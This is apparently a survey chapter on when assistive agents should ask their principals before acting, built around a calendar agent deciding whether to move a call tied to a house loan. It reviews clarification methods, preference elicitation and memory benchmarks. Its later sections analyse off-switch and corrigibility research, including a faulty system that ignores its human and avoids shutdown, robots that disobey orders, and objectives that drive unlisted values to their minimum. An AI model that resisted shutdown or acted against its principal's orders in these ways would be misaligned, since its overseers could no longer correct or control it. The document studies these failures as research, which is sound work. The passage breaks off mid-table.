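In Dong and colleagues' procedure, the conversation ends once the agent acts. In practice, the principal can often see what the agent has done and object, which shows the agent what the principal wanted. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this possibility into a method called REVOIR.

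One of their test questions, "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", is ambiguous because the film has several versions. REVOIR deals with such a question as follows.

1. The model writes up to five things the user might mean, such as the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, then divides by the total to get weights that add up to 1.
2. It writes five clarifying questions. For each one, it plays a user with each of the possible intents and writes the reply that user would give.
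3. After each simulated reply, it updates the weights, drafts the answer it would now give, and grades that answer against the possible intents. The value of the question is the average grade, minus a cost for the words that the user would have to read and write.
4. It grades the answer it could give immediately. If the user can correct a wrong answer, it adds the expected value of a second attempt, minus the trouble of writing the correction.
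5. It asks the best question if that has a higher value than answering now.

REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction by subtracting the largest weight from 1. If it gives the 1947 film a weight of 70%, the estimated chance that the user will object is 30%. Asking first would take every user's time, while answering first would take extra time only from the 30% who meant something else, so answering first is often better if a wrong answer does no harm.

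The researchers used the small model Llama 3.1 8B to test whether REVOIR asks fewer questions when users can correct its answers. With generous limits on message length, it asked an average of 5.2 questions when its first answer was final. When users could correct it, it asked 2.4 questions and received 1.2 corrections, and its answers were slightly better. The researchers also tested a method that keeps asking until its uncertainty falls below a set level. It asked 3.9 questions when its first answer was final, but 9.9 when users could correct it, and it also received 2.0 corrections. It asked more because it did not account for the possibility that a correction might burden the user less than another question.

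A correction is less dependable for the Thursday call, because it might come too late. Suppose the agent moves the call and sends a notice. If the call was crucial, there is a 90% chance that the principal reads the notice in time, and putting the call back takes 10 minutes. The expected loss from moving a crucial call is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2,000 = 209 minutes, instead of 2,000. If we ignore the few seconds it takes to read the notice, asking is better only when 209p is greater than 3, which means p is above 1.4%. An agent that has seen only the calendar entry should move the call and send a notice, but an agent that has also seen the bank's address should ask.

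### Cooking breakfast for someone with unstated preferences

REVOIR's clearest success was on ADAPT, a benchmark in which an agent prepares breakfast in a simulated kitchen with over 230 objects. The user's request leaves out some preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The score is the percentage of those preferences that the finished breakfast satisfies.

All the methods used Llama 3.1 70B. The first figure in each pair is for users whose profiles were available as examples or for training, and the second is for new users:

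| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28% / 29% | 0 |
| Reasons step by step and asks when it chooses | 36% / 37% | 2.3 / 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask questions | 44% / 43% | 9.8 / 9.5 |
| Always asks | 52% / 51% | 22.2 / 22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 52% / 50% | 2.0 / 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 59% / 56% | 2.1 / 2.0 |
| Knows all the preferences | 66% / 66% | 0 |

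Other users' full preference profiles, given as examples, helped the model predict what a new user might care about. With these examples, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 43–44% for the fine-tuned agent, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Even without the examples, it beat the fine-tuned agent.

The calculation of value does not explain all of this improvement. REVOIR did best when it kept a separate probability for each preference. In another version, each hypothesis was a complete profile that the model had to judge as a whole. This version used the same rule for deciding when to ask, but without examples it satisfied only 33–36% of preferences, no better than the agent that asked when it chose to. The rule seems useful only if the agent has good hypotheses.

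REVOIR may also have stopped asking too soon. The researchers set the penalty for asking so low that a question was worthwhile if it raised the share of satisfied preferences by just 0.05 percentage points. REVOIR still stopped after about two questions and scored at least 7 points below the agent that knew everything.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used the ambiguous questions to test whether an agent that reasons well can work out for itself when to ask. Their agents wrote out their reasoning before each step but had no explicit method for valuing a question. When the researchers raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above "low", it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Two other small models showed similar trends.

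The researchers suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to check whether they had understood the request. This is consistent with Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's results on phone tasks, where a larger reasoning budget did not make up for information the agent had failed to look up.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of the models tested, often answered an ambiguous question by covering every interpretation, such as by listing the actors who had played Santa in four different versions. When the model used more than minimal reasoning, these direct answers scored higher than any method that asked questions, partly because the graders did not penalise length. The Thursday agent can't hedge this way because it has to put the call on one day.

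### Informative questions that don't help

Many systems choose the question that most reduces the agent's uncertainty, rather than the one that most improves its decision. They usually measure uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. Entropy is one bit for an even choice between two possibilities and zero for a certainty. A question's information gain is the expected fall in entropy from its answer.

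Suppose the agent has seen only the calendar entry and doesn't know whether the call with R. is by phone or by video. If the two are equally likely, asking which it is would gain one bit of information. Asking whether anything urgent depends on the call would gain only about 0.02 bits, because the answer is almost certainly no. An agent that maximised information gain would therefore ask whether the call is by phone or video, even though the answer doesn't affect whether to move it. The question about urgency has an expected value of 4 minutes, which is more than the 3 minutes lost by asking it.

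Restricting the agent to questions about the principal's goals wouldn't entirely solve this. Once it has read the lender's email, the agent might wonder whether the principal needs to confirm the interest rate or agree on a signing date. That question is about the principal's goals, and the answer might again provide one bit of information, but the call has to stay on Thursday either way.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information. REVOIR maximises information gain if questions have no cost and its reward depends only on how much probability it gives to the user's true intent. Information gain would be the right measure for an agent whose only task was to find out what someone wants.

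They also built a version of REVOIR that works this way but still takes account of the cost of messages. With Llama 3.1 8B and the most generous limits on length, this version asked 9.1 questions and scored 0.536 for correctness when its first answer was final. The original asked far fewer questions (5.6) and scored slightly higher (0.553).

*CLAIM* (2026) avoids some of the problem by measuring uncertainty about the model's answer. Several language models respond to a request before and after a simulated clarification, and the system groups their responses by meaning. It then picks the question that leaves the least variation among them. A question that wouldn't affect the responses scores zero. However, the measure doesn't distinguish a change that prevents a disaster from one that hardly matters. This difference between information and value may also be one reason a gate based on estimated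 information gain saved users little attention when Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues tested it in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026).

### How accurate the probabilities need to be

For the Thursday call, the agent has to distinguish a 0.1% chance of harm from a 0.2% chance. It isn't clear that current methods can do this. Dong and colleagues checked how often the model's most likely guess was right, which is little evidence of how accurately it estimates the chance of rare events.

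REVOIR's scoring would probably be too coarse. Suppose four harmless explanations of the call each score 10 out of 10, and the possibility of a lender scores 1. The lender gets a weight of 1 in 41, or 2.4%, which is 16 times the limit for staying silent. The agent would ask about nearly every call for which it could imagine a disaster. If it didn't imagine one, p would be zero and the question would appear to have no value.

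Starting from a realistic base rate would help. The agent could take the share of calls that usually turn out to be serious and adjust it for evidence such as R.'s address, instead of asking a model for the final number in one step.

### If the cost is uncertain

The calculation also needs a cost for asking. Dong and colleagues assigned every question the same cost, which they describe as a simplification, while REVOIR based the cost on the number of words beyond a set limit. Neither approach measures how much a question disturbs a particular person at a particular moment.

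If the principal is concentrating on something and would lose 15 minutes to the question, the agent should ask only when p is between 0.75% and 25%. If they would lose 20 minutes, it should never ask about this call. But when the agent doesn't know exactly how much time they would lose, asking unnecessarily is usually a smaller mistake than failing to ask. If p is 9%, moving the call without asking is 177 minutes worse than asking, whereas a needless question wastes 3 minutes. This argument is weaker for an agent that handles hundreds of entries, because it could ask needless questions many times a day.

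### If the answer is wrong

The calculation so far assumes that the principal's answer is correct. Principals have little reason to lie to their own agents, but they might approve the move without remembering who R. is. Let a be the chance that the principal recognises a crucial call when asked about it. Asking is then worth

20(1 − p) − 2,000p(1 − a) − 3.

Even a small risk of careless approval makes a large difference:

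| Chance that the principal recognises a crucial call | Ask instead of moving it when p is above | Ask instead of leaving it when p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15% | 85% |
| 99% | 0.15% | 42.5% |
| 90% | 0.17% | 7.7% |
| 70% | 0.21% | 2.7% |

If the principal recognises a crucial call 90% of the time, an agent that has seen the bank's address should leave the call alone, because a quick "yes" isn't reliable enough to justify moving it. Mentioning the bank or the deadline in the question would raise that rate and so make asking worthwhile more often.

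Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with simulated users who gave unhelpful replies, such as "Just go with your best guess", a fifth of the time. REVOIR's planning did not account for such replies, but its answers were still the best or nearly the best of the methods tested. However, an agent can easily recognise these replies as unhelpful and ignore them. The test didn't include more dangerous replies, such as a confident "yes" from someone who has forgotten about the loan.

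### If one question isn't enough

Both methods calculate a question's value as if the agent would act immediately after the answer. The agent can still ask another question, because it repeats the calculation after each reply, but it may stop asking too early if two answers are useful only in combination.

Suppose the agent could move the lender's call from Thursday to Friday morning. This works only if the bank's deadline is at the end of the day and the principal will have the paperwork by then. Each condition independently has a 50% chance of being true. If both are true, the move gains 20 minutes; otherwise it loses 2,000. Learning that one condition is true still leaves a 50% chance of losing 2,000 minutes, so the agent would leave the call on Thursday whatever the answer. Asking about only one condition therefore seems worthless.

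Asking both questions would be worthwhile. Together they offer a 25% chance of gaining 20 minutes, for an expected gain of 5 minutes. The first question costs 3 minutes and the agent needs the second in only half of cases, so the expected cost is 4.5 minutes. The agent could find this plan by looking two questions ahead, but the number of possible conversations grows quickly with each further step. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave longer lookahead to future work.

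A similar problem arises when the agent considers each calendar entry separately. Suppose Thursday afternoon has twelve entries, each with a 0.1% chance of being crucial. The expected loss from moving any one of them is 2 minutes, so no single entry justifies a 3-minute question. But the expected loss from moving all twelve is 24 minutes. It would be worth asking "Is anything on Thursday tied to a deadline?" even if the principal took 5 minutes to answer, provided they had at least a 21% chance of remembering the deadline.

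## Learning a principal's priorities in advance

One answer to the question "Is anything on Thursday tied to a deadline?" covers twelve entries. An agent can also ask about the principal's priorities before any action comes up, so that one answer settles decisions for months. Preference elicitation means asking questions designed to find out what someone values.

The benefit of asking grows with the number of decisions the answer affects. If an answer takes c minutes to give and improves each of N later decisions by an average of v minutes, the question is worth asking when N × v is greater than c. A 10-minute conversation that improves each decision by half a minute would not be worthwhile for one meeting, but it would be for more than 20.

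### One question or two hundred

Suppose an agent considers moving 200 meetings over a year and should leave 10 of them alone. Eight of the 10 are of kinds the principal could easily name, such as medical appointments, and the principal loses 100 minutes for each of these the agent moves. The other two are one-off cases like the lender's call, and the principal loses 2,000 minutes for each of those it moves.

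The agent could ask about each meeting as it comes up. Each answer takes 3 minutes, and the principal recognises an important meeting 90% of the time. Alternatively, it could ask once, "Which meetings may I never move?", which takes 10 minutes. The principal's list would include the eight familiar meetings but not the two one-offs. It would also include four meetings, such as a routine dental check-up, that the agent could have moved for a gain of 20 minutes each.

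The agent could also combine the two approaches by asking for the list and then asking separately about any unlisted meeting with someone from outside the principal's workplace. Suppose there are 12 such meetings, including both one-offs.

| What the agent asks | Questions | Minutes spent answering | Meetings wrongly moved | Meetings needlessly kept | Total loss in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
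| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4,800 |
| About every meeting | 200 | 600 | 1 | 0 | 1,080 |
| For a list in advance | 1 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 4,090 |
| For a list, then about unlisted outside meetings | 13 | 46 | 0.2 | 4 | 526 |

The single question prevents eight of the ten serious errors and takes a sixtieth of the time. But the two remaining errors do the most damage, so the total damage is nearly as high as if the agent had never asked. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is probably common, because people find it easiest to list what comes up often. An advance answer works best when it settles the familiar cases and the agent can still ask about the unusual ones.

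### Choosing which questions to ask

An agent could ask its user many questions in advance, such as which meetings it may never move. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) shows how to choose among such questions for women deciding whether to have a prenatal test. The tests can detect Down's syndrome but raise the risk of miscarriage, so the right choice depends on how each woman feels about the possible outcomes. The model had 108 outcomes, too many to ask about one by one.

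Their program starts with a probability distribution over the utilities u that a person might have, estimated from other people's answers. It then repeats four steps:

1. It finds the plan with the highest expected utility. To do this, it only needs the average utility of each outcome under its current beliefs.
2. It estimates how much the person would lose by following this plan instead of the plan that is best for their true utilities. Since it doesn't know the true utilities, it takes an average over the possible ones:

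   expected loss = average over u of [EU(best plan for u) − EU(current plan)], where EU is the expected utility for someone with utilities u.

3. If the expected loss is below a set threshold, it stops and recommends the plan.
4. Otherwise, it asks the question with the highest value of information, updates the distribution and returns to the first step.

Each question offers a choice between an outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Suppose the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst 0. If a woman prefers the certain outcome to a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the certain outcome's utility for her must be above 0.7. A traditional interviewer repeats the question with different probabilities until the woman can't choose between the two options. The program switches to a different question as soon as that question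 would do more to improve the plan.

The researchers tested the program on the recorded utilities of 51 pregnant women. It needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and its plans fell short of the best ones by an average of 0.01 to 0.04. With a stricter threshold, it asked an average of 5.9 to 9.0 questions and the average loss fell to 0.015 or less. Some losses were much larger than average, reaching 0.28 under the looser threshold. The test was easier than a real interview because the program took its answers from the records, whereas a significant share of people answer such questions inconsistently.

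An agent that manages a calendar could use the same procedure, replacing medical outcomes with kinds of meetings. It would skip any kind of meeting it will never have a reason to move, however strongly the principal feels about it.

Chajewska and colleagues valued one question at a time, so their program can overlook questions that are useful only in combination, like the two about moving the lender's call to Friday. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, avoided this by planning the whole conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a model of sequential decisions in which part of the situation, here the person's utilities, is hidden. Each question carries a penalty and may get a wrong answer, and the process ends when the program makes its decision. Most of the computation is done in advance. For a problem with four outcomes it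 took more than three hours, after which the program could choose each question in hundredths of a second. However, its approximations were loose enough that it sometimes went in loops or asked nonsensical questions. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, choose questions by worst-case regret instead.

### Guessing the rest from other people

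People have many preferences but will answer only a few questions, so the agent has to infer their other preferences from those answers. It can do this because preferences tend to be correlated. For example, someone who wants a detailed explanation often wants worked examples too.

In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) used such patterns to tailor answers to medical, mathematical and everyday questions. Their method learns the patterns from other users' complete profiles, asks a new user five questions, and predicts the remaining preferences. Each user cared about only two to four of the 20 to 30 criteria for a task, so an agent asking at random would usually have missed them. Using a statistical model with about 12,000 parameters, the method produced answers that matched simulated users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with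 68.5% for an 8-billion-parameter language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. Most of the gain came from the learned patterns, while adapting the questions to earlier answers saved about one question per conversation.

Inference of this kind works less well for people with unusual preferences. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, analysed this problem with a simple model. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes. A share α of users belong to the first group. Each preference departs from the group's usual answer with probability p, independently of the others. The system knows α and p but not the user's group. It asks about k preferences and guesses the others, getting B of them wrong. The user's utility is

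U = n − k − B,

so answering a question is as bad as getting one wrong guess.

Suppose there are 10 preferences and each has a 10% chance of departing from the group's usual answer. The average utilities are then:

| Groups | No questions | One question |
|---|---|---|
| Equal in size | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| 90% and 10% of users | 8.2 | 7.4 |

With equal groups, one answer usually reveals the user's group, which improves the other nine guesses. With unequal groups, an answer typical of the minority raises the chance that the user belongs to it from 10% to only 50%, which isn't enough to change the guesses. Further questions don't raise the average above 8.2 either, so the system should ask nothing.

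But that average combines a utility of 9 for users in the majority with 1 for users in the minority, who get nine wrong guesses out of ten. In general, Park and colleagues found that asking no questions is best when answers are noisy or one group is much larger. One question is often enough when the groups are similar in size and the answers are reliable. More questions can help when there are many preferences and the system has a strong but uncertain guess about the user's group.

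The researchers then gave extra weight to the users who were worst off. A little extra weight raised the best number of questions to ask, but more weight lowered it again. This was partly because answering questions reduces a user's utility so much in the model that a user who answers all n of them ends up with zero. When the researchers made this reduction smaller and used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the best number rose steadily, from four questions when the goal was the highest average utility to all ten when they gave inequality the most weight.

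Most people who block out midday on their calendars might be protecting lunch, while a minority need the time for dialysis or prayer. A calendar agent that relies on what most people mean would move the entry for everyone. The case for asking is stronger than the model suggests, because all wrong guesses count as equally bad in the model. Moving someone's dialysis is much worse than moving their lunch, so asking can be worthwhile even if only one user in ten needs the question.

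### Letting a language model lead the interview

The earlier programs were limited to questions about outcomes their designers had listed, whereas a language model can generate questions about anything and follow up on unexpected answers. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They call it generative active task elicitation and first described it in 2023.

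In one study, 388 people each had five minutes to convey their preferences. Some wrote a description and some labelled existing examples. Others answered questions from GPT-4, which were yes-or-no, open-ended, or about examples it had invented for them to judge. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases, such as which news articles they would like or when they would find it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread.

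Open-ended questions led to better predictions than written descriptions did for news articles and for a task about valid email addresses. The two did about equally well on the moral cases. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and some said the questions raised considerations they hadn't anticipated.

This is probably the most useful result for the Thursday agent. A principal who lists immovable meetings may never think of the loan, but being asked "Are you arranging anything outside work with a deadline this month?" could remind them of it. The experiment doesn't show how often a model would ask such a question. It measured average agreement across cases of roughly equal importance, with only 20 to 30 people for each combination of method and task.

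### Turning answers into standing instructions

Once the agent has an answer, it must store it and use it at the right time. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running between tasks, describes a stored fact as evidence to reason about and a stored preference as a standing instruction to apply. For example, "R. works at a bank" is a fact that might lead the agent to check further, while "never move calls with the bank" is a preference that directly controls what it does.

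Users gave software agents standing instructions before language models existed. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) describes the Electric Elves, a system of software agents that rescheduled meetings, among other tasks. Users could forbid particular actions or results, and some forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. The agents also avoided steps that would later leave them with no permitted option.

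When instructions are written in ordinary language, the agent must also work out which ones apply. *Interpreting User Requests in the Context of Natural Language Standing Instructions* (2023) tested this on more than 2,400 conversations, with instructions such as searching for a hotel whenever the user buys tickets to an event. The best method produced exactly the right actions in only 46% of cases. The models tested are now old, but newer agents still have trouble finding the right instruction.

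Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested whether agents could learn how their users wanted them to behave, including when to ask before acting. Four simulated users, based on disguised characters from television comedies, worked with each agent for 99 sessions. They revealed their preferences only by reacting to what the agent did. Afterwards, the agents had to choose the setting that each user preferred:

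| What the agent could draw on | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.2% |
| No memory | 49.6% |
| Three systems that search past exchanges | 49.9–50.0% |
| A summary file that the agent reads in full | 59.2% |

Agents that were told the right setting chose it at least 96% of the time, so the main difficulty was getting the preference to the agent. Searches returned records of what the agent had done, but rarely of how the user felt about it. Only 7 of 334 sampled search results contained a preference that applied, compared with 60 of 111 samples from the summary file. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder. A search found the reminder but not the objection, and the agent chose to keep contacting the user unprompted.

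This suggests that an agent should always keep its principal's most important instructions in view. Memory that works well can improve a working relationship. In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), people grew more satisfied with agents that remembered their preferences over successive sessions.

### Priorities that nobody can list

The answers will be incomplete, however well the agent stores them. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) points out that it may be impossible to list every harmful thing an agent could do in an open-ended setting. The principal with the house loan could spend an hour listing priorities and still not mention a call with someone named R.

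Some preferences don't exist until a case arises. A principal may have no view on whether a colleague's farewell lunch matters more than an hour of preparation for a presentation until the two clash. If the agent asks months earlier, the principal can only guess. The form of the question may also shape the answer. Chajewska and colleagues note that different methods of measuring utilities give very different results for the same person, and that even the order of the probabilities in the gambles used to measure them changes the final values. But Li, Tamkin and colleagues found that people who had answered a model's questions judged the test cases much as people who had written descriptions of their preferences did, so an interview need not push people towards new opinions.

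An agent should therefore treat an advance answer as strong evidence about familiar cases and weak evidence about new ones. "You can move anything except client meetings" makes it less likely that an ordinary call matters, but it is weak evidence about a call with a bank if the principal wasn't thinking of banks.

### Answers that the agent stretches too far

Agents tend to apply a stored preference wherever the subject comes up. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations in which the same preference should guide the answer in one situation but not the other. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. The user has plenty of credit in the first version but can afford only coffee from a self-serve urn in the second. In the second version, Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn and get coffee at another shop later.

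Eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs. They answered both situations appropriately in only 3.6% to 18.3%. The scoring may be too harsh, since some people who drink only hand-poured coffee would rather wait than use the urn. The models also did better when they could choose from prepared replies, which suggests they noticed the difference between the situations more often than their own answers showed. Telling them that a true preference may not apply helped them more when they chose replies than when they wrote their own.

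The summary file tested by Li, Chen and colleagues had a similar fault. When a user wanted different behaviour at work and at home, agents with the file applied the preference for one setting in the other in 26.9% of cases. Scheduling agents have also over-generalised from past answers.

Applying a permission too broadly is more dangerous than applying a prohibition too broadly. If the principal says "don't ask me about internal calls", an agent that mistakes "sync with R.", a call with the lender, for an internal call will move it without asking. The agent could reduce this risk by storing the principal's words along with the case that prompted them, and by asking at the time which calls the instruction covers: "Is that only for calls with your own team?"

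### Answers that go out of date

Boutilier's method assumes that a person's utilities never change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks to measure how often preferences change. Participants named an experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The rate for preferences in general is probably lower, because participants chose ones they thought might change.

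The researchers then tested 25 models on six-month conversation histories with simulated users. One user liked to discuss ideas through probing questions but wanted direct advice after she became a chief executive. She mentioned the new job but not the change in her preference. When the models answered questions about changed preferences wrongly, all 25 chose the outdated preference more often than if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. The best model answered 52.8% of all the questions correctly, although the researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 percentage points.

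An agent that learns its user has a new job has good reason to ask whether its stored answers still hold, because it can't tell from the job alone what kind of advice the user now wants. It needn't ask about all of them, since *PersonaMem-v3* found that, in a sample of real users' activity over time, 77% of interests kept recurring and 13% faded.

Old permissions need checking sooner than old prohibitions. An outdated "never move calls with R." wastes about 20 minutes of the principal's time by keeping a harmless call in place, but an outdated "you can always move calls with R." could lose them the house. With the earlier figures, the agent should move a call without asking only if the chance that it is crucial is below 0.15%. Suppose that chance is zero when the principal gives the permission and grows by 0.1 percentage points a month as the principal's life changes. The agent can then rely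 on the permission for about six weeks, after which it should ask the principal to renew it or go back to checking.

The principal can also correct old answers without waiting for the agent to ask. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* suggests showing users the preferences an agent has inferred about them. If each entry includes a date and a reason, a principal who sees "Calls with R.: always movable (since March)" in the week of the loan deadline can delete it.

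## Goals missing from the agent's model

An agent can weigh only the goals it has thought of. Suppose the only explanations it considers for the entry "sync with R." are a weekly catch-up, a project update and a chat with a former colleague. Moving the call would be harmless in all three cases, so the agent puts the chance that the call is crucial at zero. Using the earlier figures, it values moving the call at 20 minutes and asking first at 17, so it moves the call without asking.

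### Why higher stakes don't help

The agent weighs a possible loss by multiplying it by its probability. If the loan isn't in the hypothesis set, its probability is zero, so the result is zero whether the principal stands to lose 2,000 minutes or 2 million. The agent therefore doesn't become more careful as the possible loss grows, as it normally would.

Imagining the principal's reply doesn't help either. In the methods of Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, the agent imagines replies only from people whose goals are on the list. None of these people is waiting for a loan, so they all approve the move, and asking appears to have no value.

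Under Bayes' rule, later evidence can't correct the mistake, because the odds start at zero. The bank's address and the email about Friday together multiply the odds by 5,000, which still leaves them at zero. A language model can avoid this by revising its list of explanations after it reads the email, but an agent that is certain the call is harmless has no reason to open the email.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes the same failure in robots that learn from people. Even a robot that carefully tracks its uncertainty only estimates which of its hypotheses is most likely to be right, and doesn't check whether all of them are wrong.

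### One in a thousand or one in a hundred

Adding the loan to the list isn't enough, because the agent also needs a roughly accurate probability for it:

| Chance that the call is crucial | Move | Ask | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18.0 | 17.0 | Move, by 1 minute |
| 1% | −0.2 | 16.8 | Ask, by 17 minutes |

Most people would call both chances "very unlikely", and an agent can't easily learn the difference from experience. If 1% of calls were crucial, the agent would still have a 37% chance of seeing none in the first 100. It would need about 300 harmless calls in a row to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 1%, which would take a year and a half at 200 meetings a year. If the rate was higher, the agent would find out by causing harm.

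A company that runs agents for many people could pool their records and estimate the rate much sooner. But it would have to learn which calls turned out to matter, and the average rate may be far below the rate for someone buying a house this month.

### Why uncertainty gives an agent a reason to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a similar problem, whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

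Let U be the action's utility for the human, with switching off counting as zero. A perfectly rational human allows the action only if U isn't negative. Compared with the better of acting and switching itself off, waiting therefore gains the robot

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E is an average over the robot's beliefs about U. Δ is above zero only if the robot thinks that the action might help and also that it might do harm.

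The Thursday call fits this game, with a confirmation request in place of the off switch. U is 20 minutes if the call is harmless and −2,000 if it is crucial, so Δ is the smaller of 20(1 − p) and 2,000p. Waiting gains 4 minutes at p = 0.2%, before subtracting the time the question takes, and nothing at p = 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot benefits from the human's decision because it reveals whether U is positive.

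The robot's incentive becomes weaker if the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. For a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

Δ = σ² × s − |μ| × c.

Here s measures how strongly the human's decision responds to U, and c is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If the robot is certain, σ² is zero and only the second term remains. The robot then expects to lose by waiting, because it expects every correction to be a mistake. Similarly, an agent that is sure the Thursday call is harmless would regard a refusal from the principal as an error.

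Later work has supported this conclusion under other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates the human's utilities from what the human communicates. When the human isn't fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those utilities.

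Designers can't solve the problem by making an agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was less useful when it was more uncertain than its evidence justified, and that the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. An agent that was equally unsure about every calendar entry would also be less useful, because it couldn't tell which ones to ask about.

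### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) showed that an agent can be uncertain and still have no reason to defer. In Carey's example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50. The human knows which value is correct, but the system considers them equally likely.

In 10% of cases, a programming error changes the minus sign to a plus. θ is still hidden from the faulty system, but it now calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends. Adding an off switch makes no difference, because the system also rates shutting down below the risky action for either value of θ. In 5% of cases, the error occurs when θ = 1 and the human loses 50. That is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, while the most the human can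 gain in any case is 2.

The Thursday agent could make a similar mistake. It might be very unsure whether R. is a colleague or a friend but have no reason to ask, because moving the call would be harmless either way. Carey concludes that the off-switch argument works only if a system is uncertain about everything that could matter, and calls reasoning over all such possibilities intractable. Carey prefers a small, separately verified component that obeys shutdown commands even when the rest of the system is wrong. In the example, hard-coding obedience raised the expected result to 0.9, although a faulty system would still avoid the switch altogether if it could.

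Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, tested what happens when a robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Their simulated human judged actions by 10 features and sometimes gave poor orders. The robot inferred the human's preferences from these orders and did what seemed best, even if that meant disobeying the latest order. When its model lacked some of the features, the robot obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot obey more often, and it still did better than the always-obedient one.

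Following instructions wouldn't save the loan, since the principal asked the agent to clear the afternoon. But the results suggest that an agent should err towards listing too many possible goals rather than too few. This is easy for a language model, which needs only a few seconds to list a dozen things that might depend on a call.

### When the principal can't see what the agent sees

The original off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed this assumption. In their example, an agent has some code for deleting files that works on only one version of an operating system. The user knows which version the computer has, while the agent knows which version the code is for. Running the code has these values:

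| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero. If the agent always asks "May I run the code?", the user should agree only on version 2.0, which gives an average value of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the agent instead runs code for version 1.0 without permission and asks first only for the other kind, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So the agent sometimes does best by acting without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational.

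The agent would have no such reason if it could tell the user everything it had observed, because the user could then make the best decision alone. This is another argument for including the bank and the deadline in a question about the Thursday call. However, Garber and colleagues found that limited communication can make an agent defer less often than no communication. They also assumed that asking has no downside, whereas the question about the Thursday call takes 3 minutes.

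### What happens to goals an objective leaves out

An agent can also gradually undermine a goal missing from its model. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied an agent whose objective includes only some of the things a person values. Everything the person values competes for limited resources. They proved that if the agent pursues its objective until it can make no further progress, everything left out falls to its lowest possible level. If anything left out were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it and spend the freed resources on something in the objective.

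Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, but they tell the system to maximise only the first two. Limited attention and screen space mean that the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. Here is one way this could go, with invented starting values and a minimum of zero for each amount:

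| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 17.6 |
| Partway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
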